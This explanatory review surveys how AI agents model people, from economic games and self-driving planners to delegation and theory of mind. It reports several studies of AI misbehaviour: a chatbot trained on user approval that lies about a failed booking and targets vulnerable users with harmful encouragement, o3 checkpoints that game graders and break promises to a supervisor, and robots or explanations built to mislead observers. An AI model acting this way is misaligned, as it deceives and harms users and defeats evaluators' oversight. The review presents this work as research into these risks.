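*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records of economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models trained specifically on human behaviour, but they underestimated how much people differ. An agent with this weakness could correctly predict that half of people coordinate and still not expect some to be very reliable and others hardly reliable at all.

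Newer models seem to be getting more rational in their own choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that in six of seven model families, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often. Most of the older models could calculate expected value too, but they gave more weight to the details of the scenario. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) also reports that differences between how models and people play strategic games have persisted across model generations.

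However, a model can choose differently from people and still predict them correctly. The differences also go beyond models being too rational. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between a standard product and a more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when given hints that the purchase was a treat as when given hints that it was purely practical.

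Such hints influence people in the same direction, making them care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues could measure this for ten of the models, and found both changes in only 26 per cent of combinations of model and hint. Newer models may therefore still misjudge people, but none of these 2026 studies repeated the test in which GPT-4o expected people to be more rational than they are.

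### When people change their behaviour

A model that was accurate when its developers built it can become wrong because people respond to the agent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that more people chose zero in beauty contest games against language models than against other people. Most of those who explained this choice said they expected the language models to reason all the way to zero. Some also expected them to be more cooperative.

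An agent that had learned only from games between people would not expect them to play differently against an AI. Suppose the winning number in a guessing game is two-thirds of the average guess, and players average 36 against each other. The agent should then guess 24. If a third of the players switch to zero because they are facing an AI, the average falls to 24 and the agent should guess 16. It would still guess 24, because its records, though accurate, only show how people play against each other.

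People's behaviour also changes as they gain experience. In the 1995 experiment, players saw the results after each round and their guesses moved towards zero, so a model fitted to the first round would have become less accurate with every round. People who work with an agent also learn how it behaves. Azaria imagines pedestrians learning that a self-driving car will stop for them. Training the car on new recordings would correct its model, but the car might then drive differently, and people could adapt again.

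An agent can reduce this problem by giving more weight to recent behaviour, as the drone did. Fisac and colleagues also suggest using a fall in model confidence as a sign that the rest of the model needs updating. But the agent can detect a change in people this way only after it has made some bad predictions. To anticipate the change, the agent would need a model of how people respond to it, like the one Yu, Kasumba and colleagues used to train a partner whose moves people could interpret.

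### How accurate does the model need to be?

In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a model needs to be most accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether the interaction succeeds. In a study by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, a robot that helped people prepare tea orders needed to know how they would interpret its reach. A model of how people moved their own arms would have made no difference in that task, but a robot that hands people dishes from a rack does need one.

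The size of an agent's error can be a poor guide to how much the error matters. In the earlier choice between a joint option and a safe one, the joint option is better if the chance that the partner coordinates is above 43 per cent. An agent could misjudge that chance by 30 percentage points and lose nothing. If the true figure is 90 per cent and the agent estimates 60, it still makes the right choice. But if the true figure is 15 per cent and the agent estimates 45, an error of the same size, it takes the joint option and averages 2.05 points instead of a certain 4.

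In a driving study, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) found that a model accounting for how people treat risk predicted drivers better than the noisily rational model, especially when they made poor choices. But both models could predict what drivers would do when a traffic light was very likely to turn red, so a car that met only such lights would gain little from the better model.

Some mistakes about people do more harm than others. Markkula and Dogar distinguish between what people prefer to do and what they are able to do. A household robot that misjudges who will go first through a doorway may annoy someone, but a self-driving car that expects another driver to react faster than any human can might cause a crash.

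One suggested way to find out what a model needs to include is to ask how much an aspect of human behaviour could be simplified before interactions would change. For a car following others in one lane, a model may need only typical speeds and braking, plus the occasional driver who reacts late or brakes hard. A model without those rare drivers could be right nearly all the time and still make the car follow too closely. When cars change lanes and merge, the model probably also has to include how drivers signal their intentions and respond to each other's signals.

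Markkula and Dogar did not test these hypotheses. They acknowledge that it is easier to see what mattered after a robot has succeeded, and propose experiments that remove one part of a human model at a time. Such experiments are especially important for models learned from data, because average accuracy doesn't show whether a model is right about the behaviour that matters. For example, the planner in the cooking game had a fairly good model of its partner but still got stuck in loops.

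## Can an agent's model of people be used against them?

An agent that can predict how a person will respond to each of its actions can choose the action that gets the response it is rewarded for. If that response is bad for the person, a more accurate model makes the agent better at getting it.

### Choosing an action for the response it gets

A self-driving car can treat other drivers as moving obstacles, predicting where they will go and keeping out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that also allows for how a driver will react to the car. For each action the car could take, the planner predicts the driver's response by assuming that she does roughly what is best for her, based on a reward learned from people's driving. It then chooses the action a that gives the highest value of:

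car's reward(a, driver's predicted response to a)

If the car predicts that the driver will hold her speed whatever it does, it will wait for a gap. If it predicts that she will brake when it edges into her lane, edging in may become the better plan.

The planner found several ways to change what drivers did. It merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get her to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, and a study with real drivers suggested they could work.

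Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* presents this kind of influence as a benefit because it makes cars more efficient and, in many settings, safer. A driver who gets to cross an intersection first would probably agree. But the planner maximises the car's reward and uses the driver's reward only to predict what she will do. If the car blocks two lanes and makes her late, the planner will not account for the delay unless the designer has made it lower the car's reward.

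### When the reward is a user's approval

An agent can learn to exploit people without a separate component that predicts their behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. The researchers had the model talk to simulated users, trained it to favour replies that earned a thumbs up and avoid those that earned a thumbs down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

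In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see this and tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other tasks, it learned to encourage drug use and violence, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful things a user was considering, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training.

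For conversations that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues designed the users so that only 2 per cent were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot also learned to identify these users from their background information. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on user approval can favour a chatbot that identifies which users want harmful encouragement. In a simplified example, suppose 2 users in 100 approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98 approve only of good advice. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets 98 approvals, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100. An agent benefits in the same way from learning to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones.

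Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to steering users away from booking.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved its scores in some cases, though it was still harming users. Reading its reasoning might not have helped either, because the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

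All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. Descriptions of the vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this hint. The models were small by current standards. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify vulnerable users if something distinguishes them from other users. It did not measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

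### Does knowing about a person make an AI more persuasive?

The best-known evidence that personal information makes an AI more persuasive is weaker than it appears. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's basic demographic information. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person.

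This comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent was both an AI and better informed. Compared with GPT-4 without the information, the increase in the odds was 48.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6 per cent). The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, after which the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.07). The experiment may have been too small to measure the effect of personalisation.

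*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) did find that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total.

The largest experiments suggest that the effect is small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of 76,977 people in the UK, each on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model. Some models were given the participant's initial view and the reasons for it, and some versions also used facts such as age, gender and party.

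On average, personalisation increased the change in people's views by only 0.43 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, increasing the change from 8.34 points with a basic prompt to 10.60. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personalisation might help more in a conversation than in a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect even though they tested conversations, so a lack of back-and-forth does not explain it.

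Even so, a human model can make an AI more persuasive even if it contains little information about the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how each possible reply would change a person's view, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for two open-source models, but only by about 0.63 for models that companies had already trained extensively. The method is similar to the car planner's, but the reward is a change of opinion.

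An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Personalisation could add 0.43 points on average by moving everyone by that amount, or by moving 2 per cent of people by 21.5 points and nobody else. There is no evidence that the second pattern occurred, but because it is possible, the result is more reassuring about political campaigns aimed at millions of people than about a chatbot that singles out its most vulnerable users.

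### Pleasing the evaluator

During training, an agent has a strong incentive to predict what its grader, the person or program that scores its work, will reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, an agent that cares about the developer's wishes will behave the same as one that only wants a high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

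A summary by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as a "grader gap":

grader gap = how often the model does something when it believes only the grader wants it − how often it does so when it believes only the developer wants it

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

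| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing | Believes graders reward honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader. The models' behaviour changed much less during training when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so they had not just become more obedient to everyone.

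In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. A late version of the model answered 4.

These versions of o3 were unfinished, and newer models may behave differently. The grader in the documents was automated, so the experiment did not test how the model would treat a human evaluator. But a human evaluator can also reward work that only looks good.

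An agent that aims to please its evaluator may also pass safety tests only because it believes the evaluator wants safe behaviour. The later version of o3 would have seemed very honest to anyone who tested it only while it believed graders rewarded honesty.

### Behaviour meant to mislead

A robot that can plan a legible path can also plan one that misleads an observer about its goal. In the earlier example with two cups, suppose the robot wants the right-hand cup but first moves its hand one unit to the left. The observer then gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 0.23. If the hand instead moves straight ahead between the cups, the probability stays at 0.50, and the observer can't tell which cup the robot wants.

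*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can make a robot's goal clear to some observers while hiding it from others. The paper defines illegibility as 1 minus the legibility score. The planner gives each observer a weight between −1 and 1, which is positive if the observer should understand the robot and negative if not. It also accounts for what each observer can see. To hide its goal, the robot can move towards a decoy or avoid the observer's view.

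In one simulation, a trusted observer and a hostile one could see overlapping areas. A straight path had a legibility score of 0.438 for both. By going around the area the hostile observer could see, the robot raised its score with the trusted observer to 0.540 and lowered its score with the hostile one to zero. This was harder when the hostile observer could see everything the trusted one could. In a simulation of that case, the robot's path scored 0.390 with the trusted observer, compared with 0.431 for a straight path.

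These observers were formulas, and the robot knew in advance where they were looking and which ones to trust. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that real observers might learn to recognise a repeated trick. Hiding a goal can also be legitimate. A robot on a sensitive errand might avoid crowded areas so that onlookers cannot tell what it is doing.

Explanations can mislead people too. Kambhampati points out that an agent could use model reconciliation, which is meant to correct a person's beliefs, to give that person false ones. For instance, a rescue robot could report that an open passage was blocked to make its preferred route look best. His own example is a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. Even if the assistant means well, the user can no longer rely on its explanations to check what it is doing.

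### The case for systems that know little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into making powerful AI systems safe without having them model people. They are mainly concerned that human models make it harder to check a system's work independently. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's transport network. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. But if it also knows what reviewers approve of, it may have found a bad design that they will like.

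Suppose half of the designs a system considers are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of good designs and 10 per cent of bad ones. An approved design then has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the system learns to make bad designs so appealing that reviewers approve 80 per cent of them, that chance falls to 53 per cent. The reviewers are just as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

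Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could reverse a system's goal. This may just make a system that solves abstract puzzles bad at them, but it may make a system built to satisfy people's preferences work against those people. A system with a good model of people could also more easily hide what it is doing, predict which security flaws people will overlook, or manipulate them. If its goals include protecting what people value, someone could pressure it by threatening those things.

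A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant also think a system built to predict people is slightly more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own.

They acknowledge that avoiding human models would make AI systems less useful. People care about many things that they forget to put in instructions, and a system that knows nothing about them cannot fill the gaps. Even a transport network has to suit the people who will use it. A system that only proves theorems or controls precision manufacturing would need less knowledge of people, but someone would still have to work out how to use its results to improve people's lives.

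The proposal is therefore a poor fit for most agents that work directly with people, such as self-driving cars and coding assistants. For these agents, the argument better supports limiting what they know about people to what the task requires.

Another objection is that AI systems trained on human writing learn about people whether or not anyone intends it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that a system trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video. Llama 3.1, for example, predicted people's choices almost as well as specialised models even before Binz and colleagues trained it on psychology experiments. Removing this knowledge from a language model would probably make it much less useful.

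Avoiding human models could also make some kinds of oversight harder. If people judge how a system reasons as well as its final answer, it will learn from their feedback what they approve of. A system that gets feedback only on its results may learn less about people, but it could reach those results in ways that nobody understands. A very capable system might start learning about people later if doing so helped it achieve its goal.

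### Privacy and limits on influence

An agent can learn things about people that they have not chosen to reveal. In a simulation described in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a self-driving car slowed down in front of a driver to find out how fast she wanted to go. A car that only watched her would have wrongly concluded that she wanted to drive at its own speed, about 20 metres per second. Once the car that slowed down had learned she wanted to go faster, it could get her to change lanes, and her speed rose by 20 per cent.

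She reached the speed she wanted, but only after the car had deliberately got in her way to study her. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, similarly had a car test drivers to estimate their driving style or how attentive they were. Sadigh and colleagues give the car a reward of the form:

reward = reduction in uncertainty about the driver + λ × progress towards the car's goal

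The number λ sets how much weight the formula gives to the car's progress compared with information. The formula has no term for the driver's privacy or for the inconvenience of being tested, though a designer could add one.

An agent may also draw on more sensitive information. Kambhampati describes using a headset that measures brain activity to help estimate a person's emotional state. A coding assistant that stores past sessions could learn when a programmer is tired and likely to accept changes without reading them. It could use this to delay important questions until the morning, or to get her approval for poor work.

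Developers can limit manipulation by restricting what an agent knows about the people who score it. Williams and colleagues note that a model in training usually has no information about the paid worker who rates its answers, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share but cannot target an individual. A developer could apply the same principle more widely by letting an assistant use a person's profile to help her but not training it on her approval. However, her feedback may be the best evidence of whether the assistant is helping.

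Restricting influence is harder, because agents often have to influence people in order to help them. A robot moves legibly, for example, partly so that its partner can act sooner. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, therefore bans only certain kinds of influence. It prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A separate rule bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

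These rules would probably not cover everything the chatbots in the 2024 experiment learned to do. Encouraging someone to use drugs could clearly cause significant harm, but talking someone out of booking a flight might not. A person who depends too much on a chatbot may not belong to any of the vulnerable groups the law lists.

Enforcing such limits requires someone to notice the manipulation. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns that when a chatbot adapts its answers to what it knows about a user, the goals behind those answers are harder to inspect than the order of search results. An auditor who talks to the chatbot as an ordinary user may see only its good behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest examining conversations like those used in training, because targeted manipulation is more likely to appear there. Usually, though, only the developer has access to those conversations.

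## What research does the argument call for?

Kambhampati set out a research agenda in his 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2019. He complained that AI's best-known successes had either worked far from people, like the Mars rovers, or competed against them, like the chess computer Deep Blue. Systems that work with people would need six abilities that had received much less attention. The last column of the table gives a result that could count as success for each ability.

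| Ability | Work so far | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Model people's mental states | Models of limited planning and of what people think an agent wants | People do better with the agent than with the same agent without its model |
| Recognise desires and intentions | Inference from a few actions, if the designer can list the goals | The agent recognises goals nobody listed |
| Offer help unasked | Design principles, with few tests | Users welcome most offers, and the agent seldom misses a chance to help |
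| Behave as people expect | Planners that weigh extra effort against surprise | The benefit lasts as people get used to the agent |
| Explain itself on demand | Searches for the smallest useful correction, in small simulated buildings | People predict the agent's next choice better after an explanation |
| Earn trust | Reports of growing comfort with delegation | People rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

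Users' comfort with an agent is much easier to achieve than well-placed trust. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant for coordination work, such as assigning time slots. Users' comfort with letting it plan rose from roughly 5 to 6.5 out of 7 as they used it, and they said its behaviour had become more predictable. But people can grow comfortable with an agent whose mistakes they don't notice.

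### Four proposals from the cooking game

Carroll and colleagues ended their 2019 paper with four proposals for further research. Their clone of human players modelled people very poorly in two of the five kitchens, and it never changed how it played.

The first proposal was to build better human models. Researchers could build in assumptions about how people think, or they could record people playing with the latest agent, retrain the human model on those games and repeat. Repeating matters because a new agent leads people into situations that the old recordings don't cover. Later agents for the kitchen game have mostly trained on fixed recordings or on none, so this cycle remains largely untried. It would succeed if each round improved the agent's scores with new people.

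The next proposal was to add several human models to the population an agent trains with. The models would not have to be accurate as long as together they covered the range of human behaviour. Researchers have made the most progress on this proposal, and agents trained with partners generated from both human and simulated games have done well with real people. To show that the human data matters, these agents would have to do better than agents trained with equally varied partners generated without it.

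An agent could also adapt to its partner during use by choosing, from several models of human behaviour, the one that best fits what the partner has done so far. Some kitchen agents now use memory to adjust, and chess models can adapt to a player after 20 games, though the gains are small. An adaptive agent's advantage over a fixed one should grow as it spends more time with the same person.

The last proposal, to model people who are themselves learning, needs the most work. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues trained an agent with a simulated partner that inferred the agent's goal from its moves. This accounts for what a person infers during one game, but not for how her play changes over thirty games. A successful model would predict that change from her first few games.

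### Twelve questions for present-day agents

The agents that Bansal and colleagues had in mind in 2024 can browse the web, run code and spend money. They list twelve questions about communication, in three groups:

- The user needs to know what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it had side effects and whether it achieved the goal.
- The agent needs to know what to achieve, which preferences to respect and what to do differently next time.
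- Both need ways to check that they have understood each other. The agent also has to seem consistent, choose the right level of detail and decide which past interactions matter.

Good answers to some of these questions make others harder. In one of their examples, an agent deletes old files to save space without asking, and some turn out to be important project documents. In another, an agent that manages social media accounts reports everything it does, so the user misses the one important message, which is that a post will now appear during a sensitive event.

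One suggestion is that agents ask permission before costly or irreversible actions and give more detail about steps the user wouldn't expect. To identify those steps, an agent needs a model of what the user expects.

Even a list of the agent's abilities can mislead users. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot a public dataset about leaves, it plotted invented data. It could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew only that it could browse would have had no reason to suspect this limit.

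Researchers have made some progress on preferences, for example with the coding assistant that keeps a record of past sessions. Helping users check an agent's work looks harder, since the students who saw every edit and summary still understood their code poorly. A useful test would be to plant a harmful side effect in an agent's work and measure how often users find it and how much they have to read to do so.

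### Who should act?

An agent that can ask for permission can also hand over the work. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, separates people delegating to agents from agents delegating to people, and asks how agents should decide what to delegate. A simple rule is to hand over if:

other's expected result − cost of switching > own expected result

Suppose a coding assistant has to change a payment system. It has a 70 per cent chance of getting the change right, while the programmer has an 85 per cent chance. A correct change is worth 100 points, and interrupting the programmer subtracts 10. Handing over is worth 85 − 10 = 75 points, compared with 70 for carrying on, so the assistant should hand over.

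If she is busy and interrupting her lowers the value of handing over by 20, to 65, the assistant should carry on. But if there are three such changes and one interruption covers them all, handing over is worth 3 × 85 − 20 = 235, compared with 210 for carrying on. The assistant therefore has to look ahead, and it needs a model of human behaviour to estimate how well she will do and how much the interruption will disrupt her.

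*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) applies this idea to a whole task. It looks for the way of sharing control that minimises the expected total of the penalties for the actions taken, for having each agent in control and for each switch. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also considers how likely the person is to take control without being asked. The machine keeps control, the person overrides it, or they agree on a handover, depending on this likelihood and on how much better the person would do.

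*Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) tested whether a program could learn to delegate from results. Two simulated agents shared control of one piece in a maze. They moved it one, two or three squares at a time and made mistakes at different rates. A third program, the *manager*, chose which agent moved next. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for each ordinary move, 10 for hitting a wall and 100 for running out of time. It also lost points for using an agent, and the number depended on which agent it used.

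The manager used reinforcement learning and had no access to the agents' own rewards or reasoning. It outscored a manager that chose at random, but this is a weak comparison because a manager that always chose the more reliable agent might also have beaten random choice.

The comparison was stronger in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), which used a driving simulation to test a manager that mostly stays in the background. A car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while two other cars made little effort to avoid it. The manager chose either a "human" or an AI driver, which kept control until the car was going too fast or got too close to another car. The manager then chose again.

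When one driver made no errors, the manager learned to rely on that driver. The largest gains came from pairing a human who saw poorly in the dark with an AI that tended to overlook cars of a certain colour. That team's success rate was more than 54 per cent higher than the better driver's for right turns, and more than 175 per cent higher for left turns. In other combinations, the team sometimes only matched the better driver.

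The simulated human driver followed a set of rules, had artificially limited eyesight, and could take over at once. A real driver who has been looking away needs time to work out what is happening, and that delay could be fatal if the manager hands over control only when another car is already too close. Fuchs and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

How often an agent hands over control is a poor measure of how well it delegates. Li and colleagues had language models solve mazes with a person. The weakest model, Command R, solved only 22 per cent of mazes alone. Unlike the stronger models, it gave the person about 60 to 65 per cent of the moves regardless of who was closer to the target. On the first turn, no model let the person move without recommending a direction. This may have been sensible, because the models saw the whole maze and the person saw only part of it.

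People don't always choose well when they, rather than the AI, decide who acts. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves, and either belief can be wrong. In a chess experiment, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that play tended to get worse after people changed who did what. This may be because they switched in harder positions, but some also described the extra decision as "double thinking". The paper suggests that the AI could propose who should act and let the person make the final choice.

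Sometimes a person should do a task even when an agent would do it better. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that people may lose some of the value of an activity by delegating it, even if the agent does it well. For example, a robot that cooks better than its owner should still leave the cooking to her if she enjoys it.

A convincing delegation experiment would use real people who are busy with something else and count the time each handover takes. The agent's choices about who does each task would have to beat leaving everything to the agent, leaving everything to the person, and letting the person choose.

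### When should an agent step in unasked?

Offering help is a smaller step than taking control, but it still interrupts people. Suppose a suggestion saves a user five minutes if she wants it and wastes one minute if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants it, the agent should make the suggestion when 5p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above about 17 per cent. If an unwanted suggestion would waste five minutes by breaking her concentration, p has to be above 50 per cent.

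Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should an AI Act?* that agents often misjudge such moments because they see the *scene* (what anyone could observe) but not the *context* (what the scene means to the user). A third part of their model covers what makes an action likely, such as the user's motivation and whether she feels able to do it.

In one example, a woman listens to music on the bus after work. An agent that considered only the scene might decide this was a good time for a work reminder. If it knew she was using the music to recover from a stressful day, it would probably wait.

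Jung and colleagues derive five principles from their model. The agent should match its help to what the user is doing, consider what the situation means to her, choose the right moment, adjust how strongly it intervenes, and let her postpone, change or reject the help. These principles are sensible, but they don't specify what an agent should do when they conflict, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the model. Testers should also ask users when they would have liked help and didn't get it, because otherwise an agent that never interrupts anyone would get a perfect score.

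### Serving several people

Suppose the search-and-rescue robot has to explain its detour to a medic as well as the commander. The medic, unlike the commander, knows about the debris but wrongly believes the detour is flooded.

Kambhampati distinguishes two ways to explain a plan to people with different beliefs. A *conformant* explanation is a single message that works for everyone, so the robot would report both that debris blocks the shortest route and that the detour is dry. A *conditional* explanation depends on what each person believes, which the robot might find out by asking. The robot would then tell the commander only about the debris and the medic only about the detour.

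If ten people each have a different mistaken belief, a message shared with the whole team contains ten facts, and each person needs only one of them. Separate messages are shorter, but the commander may not know what the robot has told the medic. This could weaken the common ground they need to work together, so an experiment should measure both whether each person understands the robot and how well the team coordinates.

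Neither kind of explanation helps when people want different things. If one programmer on a team likes long comments and another hates them, both can understand the assistant perfectly and still disagree about what it should do. The team then has to decide whose preference counts, because modelling each programmer more accurately would not resolve the disagreement.

### Defining theory of mind for machines

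Researchers who claim to have given a machine a theory of mind may mean very different things. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, tries to fix this by defining the problem before choosing a method. The definition has two parts:

f: agents → models

m: environments → insights

The learning process f takes a person, or a class of people such as cooks, and produces a model m of them. The model takes the situation and returns *insights*, such as what the person intends, feels or will do next. For the cook in the narrow kitchen, m might return that she wants onions and is in a hurry. The process f changes over time, so the agent gets better at building models with experience.

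Cuzzolin also proposes eight principles for f. It should:

1. keep learning throughout the agent's life
2. start from the agent's own way of thinking when it knows nothing about the other
3. learn from both watching and interacting
4. combine imagining itself in the other's place with forming and checking hypotheses
5. look for evidence that would settle an ambiguity
6. handle beliefs about beliefs
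7. produce several kinds of insight
8. represent its uncertainty

The definition is very broad. A table of how often drivers brake would qualify as a model, since it takes a situation and returns a prediction. The definition also doesn't require the insights to be correct. Theory of mind is therefore distinguished from ordinary prediction mainly by the principles, which researchers are also most likely to disagree about.

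The second principle looks risky because, in the cooking game, agents that expected people to play like copies of themselves made poor partners. Cuzzolin limits the principle to cases where there is no other evidence and the other agent seems similar enough. However, an agent that knows nothing about someone will struggle to judge how similar she is.

Cuzzolin's review finds that most existing methods neglect lifelong learning and that almost all either simulate the other person or reason from a theory, but not both. The definition would be better supported if systems that followed more of the principles also worked better with people. Researchers could remove one principle at a time from the same agent to see which ones matter.

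### Why tests with people are expensive

A simulated partner can play a million games without getting bored or learning from them, but a person who has played with an agent is no longer new to it. In the main study by Carroll and colleagues, each of the 60 participants played with only one type of agent, so that practice with one wouldn't affect games with another. This design requires more participants, and a developer who changes the agent has to find new ones.

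Small improvements also take many observations to detect. If people prefer a new agent 60 per cent of the time, a study needs about 190 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant preference. At 55 per cent, it needs about 780.

Researchers sometimes save money by taking part in their own studies. The four human players in the shared maze completed 480 games, but Li and colleagues treat the results as describing only those players, not people in general. They usefully propose measuring what each agent can do alone before judging how it works with a person. Without that measurement, Command R's frequent handovers might have looked like good teamwork.

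Kambhampati warns engineers against deciding alone what kind of help people want. His group works with specialists in human factors, who study how people use machines, and draws on research into human teams. It also uses *Wizard of Oz* studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Researchers can use these to learn whether people want an ability before anyone spends years building it. The group also tests the finished system with people.

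Another safeguard is to register predictions before collecting data, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* did. This makes it harder for researchers to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

### Structured models or models trained on behaviour?

Proponents of modelling people disagree about which kind of model deserves the most effort. Collins and colleagues want engineers to deliberately build an understanding of people into AI agents. Cuzzolin argues that a theory of mind can explain why people act as they do, which pattern recognition cannot, and that it should work better in rare situations. For example, if a driver stops on an apparently empty road, a self-driving car whose model assumes she has a reason can infer that she has seen something its sensors have not detected.

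Cuzzolin admits that this advantage is still an open question. If an agent learns its theories from the same observations as any other model, it is unclear why those theories should work where observations are lacking. Designers could supply some of the assumptions, but then the model would depend on the designers being right.

Large models trained on behaviour, such as Centaur, have the advantage of breadth, which suits a coding assistant because its users could want almost anything. But such models make little use of instructions, so they may miss a change in the rules.

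Kambhampati accepts both kinds of model, from full descriptions of cause and effect to shallow models that capture only correlations. Carroll and colleagues suggest combining them by building theory of mind into a model learned from data. They also argue that more sophisticated models will help, since a simple model trained to imitate people already did. That doesn't necessarily follow, because their own planner used a similar model and got stuck.

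To compare both kinds of model fairly, researchers would give them the same recordings, put them in otherwise identical agents and measure how well each agent works with new people. Halfway through, the researchers could change the rules, for example by telling the cooks not to use onions. If the structured model is worth the extra design work, its agent's performance should drop less after the change.
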